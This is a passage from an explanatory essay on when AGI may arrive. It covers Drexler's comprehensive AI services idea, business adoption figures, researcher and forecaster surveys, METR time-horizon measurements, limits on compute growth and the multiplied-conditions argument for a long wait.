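3. So AI will gradually automate the development of new AI services.
4. When someone then has a task that no existing service covers, the development services can build one that does.

Drexler thinks a collection of AI services that can always add whatever service is missing is as general as AGI, without any single agent that has its own long-term goals. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the slides for a talk, he wrote, "The “C” in CAIS does the work of “G” in AGI".

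Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers part of the space. Software could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and send each task to the nearest service. This was practical in 2019, when one algorithm could find 100 close matches among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products. A task that no service covered would go to a slower and more expensive service that trained a new model for it.

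He expected AI to specialize for the same reason companies have departments. Organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations, so it makes sense to learn them separately. He wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default," and expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge.

Language models have gone against the expectation that narrow applications would come first. One network can answer questions about chemistry and customer relations, and developers can spread the cost of training it over every use. Drexler anticipated part of the reason when he pointed out that a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering. Even a narrow service might therefore need broad training.

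Some of what he described exists inside the general models. He cited a 2017 translation system built as a mixture of experts, the same design as K3. But K3's experts learn together as parts of one network, so they aren't separate services. Companies also run teams of AI agents that divide up a job, but the agents are often copies of one model, given different instructions rather than trained separately for their tasks.

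Drexler also used narrow systems to compare computers with brains, much as Moravec had used the retina. He started from the computing power of image classifiers, speech recognizers and translators, guessed roughly how much of the brain does similar work, and scaled up to 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. In 2017, a $150,000 machine could do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If his guesses are anywhere near right, a lack of software and training, rather than speed, kept AI narrow in 2017.

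His argument also affects how to date AGI. If general ability can come from a collection of systems, it may arrive before any one model qualifies as AGI, as Cotra also allowed. In that case, there may be no particular day on which it arrives.

### General systems in narrow jobs

The third prediction has held up well so far. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which frequent users of AI at work report spending less time on searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Many companies use general models mainly for programming or customer service.

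A customer service bot built on a general model may look like narrow AI, but the company can give the same model a different job by changing its instructions. The fact that most uses are narrow is therefore poor evidence that general AI is far away.

How common AI is at work depends on the question:

- When the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about any business function instead. On that wording the share rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, as Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows.
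- More than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This figure comes from the payment records of companies that use Ramp, a corporate-card provider, and they may not be typical. It also leaves out free tools.
- In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.
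- Among US employees, 53 percent use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent use it daily, by Kemp's figures. A separate study with Gallup put weekly use at 28 percent, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*.

Large firms are ahead. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the census data by firm size and finds 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, against 21 to 24 percent among those with fewer than 50. It also notes that an executive order has required the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" since October 19, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

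AI has affected businesses much less than one might expect from these numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports McKinsey's yearly survey, in which 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6 percent called the impact significant and put it at 5 percent of profit or more. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. Nine in ten of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In the census data, 95.7 percent of firms reported no change in employment from AI, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases.

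Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because if AI saves every company in an industry the same amount, competition may make them pass the savings on to customers. The census and executive surveys also date from early 2026 or before and cover a period when models were much weaker. But the McKinsey figure is from August and has hardly changed.

### Whether diffusion takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect results like these. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that this spread takes decades even when the methods improve quickly.

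Safety is one reason adoption has been slow. Hospitals adopted a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and outside researchers later found that it missed two thirds of cases. Experiences like that make organizations and regulators careful. Another reason is that new technology often brings large gains only after people reorganize their work. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors.

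Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The executives' 1.5 hours a week is close to the top of that range. The census figures are rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that pace, 90 percent of businesses would use AI in 2034, though many might barely use it.

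The best evidence on the other side is how much customers are paying. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records in contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion. Some businesses are also changing what they buy. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

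Revenue shows that demand is spreading faster than almost anyone expected, but it measures what customers spend rather than what they gain. Revenue of a hundred billion dollars is still less than a thousandth of world economic output. If it doubled every year, it would pass 1 percent of output in under four years, but about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents say that operating costs already limit their use of AI. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

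Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about hospitals and courts but wrong about software companies, where mistakes are usually easy to fix and the customers already know how to reorganize their work around new tools.

Slow diffusion could delay transformative AI by decades without delaying AGI, and Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as a separate disagreement. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may have to learn some jobs by doing them, as Waymo's cars gained experience city by city. In those jobs, slow adoption would also slow the growth of AI's abilities.

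## What do surveys and forecasters expect now?

Most dates people quote for AGI come from asking experts rather than from calculating how much computing power AGI needs. AI researchers and expert panels tend to give years around 2050. Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, give around 2030, and heads of AI companies give 2028 or 2029. They all have much the same public evidence, so the 20-year gap needs explaining.

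### Surveys of AI researchers

The first polls were small. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose median date for superhuman AGI was 2045. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about 550 people when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the 170 who replied, the median year for a 50 percent chance of this was 2040 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016).

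AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so its surveys are the best record of how their opinions have changed. The main question is when there will be high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that beat human workers at every task. In 2016, the median forecast from 352 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences was 2061. Respondents from Asia expected it more than 30 years sooner than those from North America, according to Everitt and colleagues. Both groups had presented at the same conferences, so technical knowledge probably doesn't explain a difference that large.

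*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, which asked when machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. That should be easier than doing every task, but the median forecast hardly changed, at 2060. The same researchers also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Despite three years of fairly fast progress in AI, these respondents had moved their forecast for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076.

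AI Impacts reported that expected dates for human-level performance moved earlier by one to five decades, depending on the question, between its surveys of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT came out in the 14 months between the two surveys. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues found that the 2,778 respondents in 2023 also gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by 2027.

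| Asked in | Who | What had to arrive | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 conference attendees | superhuman AGI | 2045 | 36 |
| 2012–13 | 170 researchers | most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | new respondents | over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | every task | 2060 | 38 |
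| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | every task | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old. The paper's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that researchers' expectations have moved earlier again.

### What a change of wording does

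The 2023 respondents' date for every occupation (2116) is 69 years later than their date for every task (2047), which may be because of the order of the questions. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do several particular jobs, including one that the respondent expects to be among the last. It doesn't ask this before the question about tasks. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will naturally give a later date for all occupations.

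Even with the same definition, the wording of a question can change the dates people give. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents for the year by which the probability would reach 10, 50 or 90 percent, and asked others for the probability by certain years. People generally give later dates when the question fixes the years. Sarma and colleagues put this effect at 10 to 15 years, about as large as the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that made headlines. That change is still real, since AI Impacts used the same mix of questions both times, but with different wording the 2047 estimate could easily have been 2040 or 2055.

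A small change in the threshold can matter even more. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans do for pay. The medians were:

- 21.5 percent of tasks were already feasible to automate
- 40 percent would be in five years, and 60 percent in ten
- 90 percent would be in 25 years, or 2043
- 99 percent would be in 50 years, or 2068.

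The respondents expected AI to take as long to go from 90 to 99 percent of tasks as to reach the first 90 percent. If they are right, two forecasters who expect the same progress can give dates for AGI that are 25 years apart, because one defines AGI as AI that can do 90 percent of tasks and the other sets the threshold at 99 percent.

Critics have raised the same problem with newer surveys. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which the institute asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. Very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked, and dates for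 AGI can't vary nearly as much. But the example shows that people may not have a settled number in mind before someone asks for one.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They argue that this practice treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They prefer surveys that ask scientists about their own field, such as one of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in 2025. In that survey, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

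The 76 percent result is better evidence about researchers' confidence in one method than about their timelines, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away. The question didn't mention a date, so someone who expects AGI by 2035 thanks to one more good idea would have agreed with the majority. What counts as a "current approach" has also changed since the AAAI members answered. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, and it isn't clear whether those members would call this scaling.

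### The expert panel and Metaculus

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a system would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives this century.

These dates are for when most panelists would *agree* that such a system exists. AGI itself could arrive years earlier, given how people argued over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

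Another of the panel's answers suggests that this definition of AGI is very demanding. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important as agriculture was, but their AGI forecast implies only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, but these experts seem to think that AI could transform the world before it beats professionals in every occupation, so a date of 2050 for AGI in this sense doesn't mean that they expect little change until then.

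Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, and its rules are quite different:

- The weaker version needs a single system that passes a simple Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation. It must also solve 90 percent of a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, match a good student on the mathematics SAT and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.
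- The stronger version needs a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, an average of 90 percent on exam questions in dozens of subjects, and 90 percent on programming problems from job interviews. The system also has to control a robot that assembles a model car.

According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025, even on questions whose criteria include robotics. They say that prediction markets in general have central estimates in the 2030s.

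Part of the gap between Metaculus and the panel comes from these rules. A system could pass every exam on the list and still be unable to run a project for a month, which many professionals have to do. But Metaculus's criteria are stricter in another way, because they include physical work and the panel's definition doesn't. The participants also differ. People choose to forecast on Metaculus, and those who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it are probably more likely to take part. They can also change their forecasts on any day, whereas a survey records opinion in a single month.

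### What company leaders say

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon'*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* profile). He has also proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Most human professionals would fail that test, so his early date can't be the result of an easy standard.

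Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028. By late 2025, the leaders of the main AI companies were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

These leaders have an obvious interest in predicting early dates. They have to persuade investors to pay for data centers that only make sense if AI becomes much more capable, and a leader who expected AGI in 2050 would have trouble raising the money or hiring the best researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that we should be skeptical of anyone who assesses a technology they have a financial stake in. But leaders also see models months before academics and the public do. The best way to weigh their interest against their knowledge is to check how their past predictions turned out.

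Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score this a year from now, and contrasts it with forecasts that specify what they predict, such as the AI Futures Project's date for automating coding at AI companies. Benaich grades his own predictions every year. Of the ten in the previous report, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research. "As soon as" describes the early end of a range, so this date shouldn't be compared with a median.

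### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but many of the people who made them have also predicted smaller milestones. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had mostly overestimated it.

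| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | about 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40 percent by the end of 2025 |
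| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows.

The mathematics question comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. Researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey. Few other forecasts were much closer. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81 percent and the least optimistic quarter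 at 30 percent. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was an exception. He predicted a solution in July 2025, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

This error bears on the survey dates for AGI. The researchers' date for the mathematics problem was 2054, seven years later than the date their colleagues gave in 2023 for machines that are better than people at *every* task. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either. But the respondents evidently thought such a proof would be one of the last things AI managed. It came while models were still unreliable at ordinary office work, so the researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed, and one can't correct their AGI date just by subtracting 28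 years.

Most of the questions forecasters got wrong were about tests whose answers software or experts can check. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on the economy by now. The panel's definition of AGI includes a lot of work that nobody can grade automatically, and we may learn little about that work from past errors about mathematics. Cautious forecasters would also look better now if the faster progress that began in 2024 had ended. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

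How accurate the leaders have been depends on how one scores predictions that come true late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. Only one was correct, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by then, and Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Five predictions are too few for a percentage to mean much, and the site picks the most prominent ones. It also counts predictions that come true after their deadline as wrong. Todd thinks that allowing six to 18 months for what leaders expected in six would have worked well in the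 recent past.

That rule multiplies the forecast time by one to three. Applied to Hassabis's two to three years, it gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. The multiplier might be much larger for AGI than for the next model's abilities, but even late 2035 is well before the panel's date.

### Whether AGI is always 20 years away

People have long joked that AGI is always 20 years away. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this against 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction was that it would arrive within 15 to 25 years of the prediction being made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already failed. Critics of expert polls still cite this record. Émile Torres did so when the 2023 survey came out, according to Breezy Scroll.

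The large surveys don't show researchers always putting AGI the same distance away. If they did, the forecast date would move a year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022 the median date stayed at about 2060 and the wait fell from 45 years to 38, as we would expect if people had a particular date in mind. In 2023 the wait fell to 24 years, and the expert panel's date of 2050 was also 24 years away when the panel gave it. The joke that AGI is always 20 years away may only now be becoming true, with the median staying two decades ahead from here on. A wait of that length is convenient for forecasters, since it is near enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

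Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known people who publish dates for when they expect AGI. They generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters respond to evidence, but they may be giving too much weight to the latest few models.

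### Why the medians stay near mid-century

The definitions have become harder to satisfy. In 2013 the median forecast for AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person was 2040. In 2026, after 13 years of rapid progress, the panel's median was 2050, but for a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk job. Under that definition, a single occupation that AI can't handle is enough to delay the date.

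Averaging can also make a forecast date later. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because nobody can give a date much before the present and a few people gave dates centuries away. Most later surveys avoid this by averaging probabilities instead of years, but skeptics can still have a large effect. Suppose five people give the chance of AGI by 2045 as 95, 60, 55, 10 and 5 percent. Three of the five think it more likely than not, but the average is 45 percent, so the group's published date for a 50 percent chance would be later than 2045. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that using the median opinion instead changes the results a lot, but expressed very low confidence that this is the better method.

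The conditions attached to the forecasts, by contrast, make the medians earlier. The panel assumed that AGI will arrive this century, and AI Impacts assumed that science will continue without major disruption.

Slow updating probably matters more than averaging. When the panel began answering on April 20, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Going from 1.5 hours to eight by 2030 would require doubling about every year and a half, and the first doubling had appeared before the survey closed. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, so they weren't quite as far behind.

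The same panel changed its forecasts only slightly over the previous nine months. In mid-2025 the institute had asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale in which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered again, 74 percent stayed within a point of their earlier forecast. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Moving slowly is often wise, because most surprising news matters less than it first seems to, but a forecaster who keeps getting surprised in the same direction should move further each time. Someone who already expects to give an earlier date next year is giving too late a date now. Hassabis, who says he is "updating nearer and nearer", may have the same problem, though his forecast was much earlier to begin with.

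## What is the case that AGI is still decades away, and how is it answered?

Survey medians near 2050 may partly reflect slow updating, but there are also four arguments that recent progress will stop short of AGI and the wait will be long. They are that computing power can't keep growing this fast, that AI is much weaker at work that is hard to score or practice, that too many separate conditions have to hold, and that automating AI research may not speed it up much. The usual evidence for recent progress is METR's chart of time horizons, which has largely replaced comparisons with the brain as a basis for forecasts.

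### METR's time horizons

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The procedure, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has three steps:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
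2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50 percent.

If t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and k sets how steep the curve is, then

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k).

With k = 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon completes half of eight-hour tasks and 80 percent of two-hour tasks. With a smaller k, the curve is flatter and the 80 percent horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50 percent one. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster.

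In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and they estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. (The two endpoints alone give four months, or about five doublings in 20 months.) If horizons keep doubling at the estimated rate, they will reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

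A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean AI can do every job that takes a person 27 hours. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. The human testers also knew no more about a task than a new employee would, so an experienced employee would often be faster. Performance is uneven even within the test. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

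The time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That error matters little for a forecast, because it amounts to about four months of growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that could matter more. Multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes the relationship was close to regular, which better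 supports extending the trend.

The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, show how confusing the long horizons can be. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour figure had a wide margin of error, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. November's figure of 27 hours was close to her January forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

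### Whether compute can keep growing

Larger models cost more to train, and at some point nobody will be able to pay for the next step. *AI in 2030*, a fairly optimistic 2025 report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that the largest training runs can keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. They would then use about 1,000 times the compute of 2025's largest models, on a cluster of chips costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI found no compelling reason for growth to stop sooner, though it thought investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate tightly, or chips and power could run short.

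By Epoch AI's own figures, growth can't continue at that rate for long after 2030. The world's stock of leading AI chips grows about 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training run grows four- to fivefold. The largest run used about 2.5 percent of the stock in 2025, so at these rates a single run would need every chip in the world sometime between 2030 and 2032. Funding would run out at about the same time. Two years of 4.5-fold growth after 2030 would multiply compute by 20. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, the cluster needed for that run would cost about $2 trillion.

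Spending on AI is already very large. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis discussed whether debt could support more than $10 trillion of capital spending on AI by the end of the decade.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated in 2025 how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. Both horizons and compute had grown at steady rates since 2019, and researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. They concluded that the two growth rates should be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of horizons. Under OpenAI's own projections of its compute, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability as much as seven years later than the simple trend implies. Under their model, AI cannot speed up research without more compute.

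The same rule gives these dates for a horizon of one working year at 50 percent reliability, if compute slowed today:

| Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time of horizons | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold, as now | 3.6 months | autumn 2028 |
| 2.3-fold, in line with the stock of chips | 6.5 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.4-fold, with spending flat and chips getting cheaper | 16 months | spring 2035 |

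Growth in compute probably won't slow immediately. If it slows only at the end of 2030, time horizons on the present trend will exceed 150 working years by then, so either the trend will have broken for some other reason or the measure will no longer mean much. One such reason is that compute for reinforcement learning can't keep outpacing total training compute. It could do so for a while because it started as a very small share of the total, but not once it takes up much of the budget.

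A slowdown could easily delay AGI by several years, but a delay of several decades is harder to explain this way. Even if time horizons doubled only every 16 months, they would grow about five-million-fold in 30 years. Someone who expects AGI in the 2050s probably has to believe that time horizons don't measure what AGI requires.

### Judgment, learning and physical work

There is some evidence that AI models do poorly at work with no clear right answer. METR included such work in its November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning depends on quick checks,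 and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Companies' records of their own work give another reason to doubt that AGI is near. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. These figures come from a November report in which OpenAI called the results a "jagged frontier".

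Ramez Naam, a technology writer, built a broader case on the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. At 80 percent reliability, he got 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026. He put the equivalent for OpenAI's internal work at 12 minutes and for Google's at nine minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The gap grew between June and October.

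Some of this gap comes from Naam's extrapolation. METR's own November measurement was 27 hours at 50 percent reliability, and the 80 percent figure has to be lower. When he compares the same models, he gets much smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Real requests can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a missing file or an unclear instruction. If 15 percent of requests are like that, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so its 80 percent horizon will be very short. An agent that succeeds on nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours is clearly useful for more than 12 minutes of work. But Naam is right that the benchmark overstates what companies get from these models, and even a tenfold gap would take a year to close at the present doubling time.

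Learning on the job may be a bigger obstacle. Human employees become more valuable over months as they learn how a company works, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can keep notes, but it doesn't build up skill in the same way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan) has made this argument for a year and a half. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Learning on the job is another case of the problem of learning from little experience, and it applies to every occupation that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has to consider.

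AI is further behind at physical work. One prediction for 2027 that came up in a recent debate between AI forecasters was that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. This lag matters a great deal if AGI is defined as doing every task, but much less if it is defined as doing most cognitive work. The lag also slows some cognitive work, because biologists have to wait for experiments to test their ideas. Epoch AI expects that any drug approved by 2030 will already have been in development in 2025.

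The usual reply is that people have claimed limits like these before and AI has passed them. In 2025, Epoch AI gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement, but AI did this less than a year later.

### The proofs of 2026 and Patel's change of mind

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

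Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, shortened his timelines mainly because of progress in mathematics. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. By his account, models failed at four-digit addition in 2023 but have since settled hundreds of questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades.

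Patel concedes that AI does best on well-defined problems, such as the search for a counterexample. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians care about a conjecture mostly for the ideas its proof produces, whereas AI companies want methods that work and care little about why. Many advances in AI have come from combining existing ideas and persistently trying things. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already identified its main ingredient, attention.

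The comparison with AI research is limited because ideas there are harder to test. A computer can check even a clever proof with little computing power, but testing a new training method requires training a model with it, and results from small models can be misleading. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a small test would have undervalued one of the most important inventions of the past decade. AI can probably generate ideas for AI research as fast as it generates proofs, but testing them will take far more computing power.

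For Patel's conclusion to hold, AI that can't learn on the job must also become good enough at AI research to solve that problem or make up for it some other way. The mathematics results don't show that it will.

### Ten conditions multiplied together

The most confident published case for a long wait is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which lists ten things that all have to happen and multiplies their probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent.

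By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and that people have deployed at scale. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
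| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
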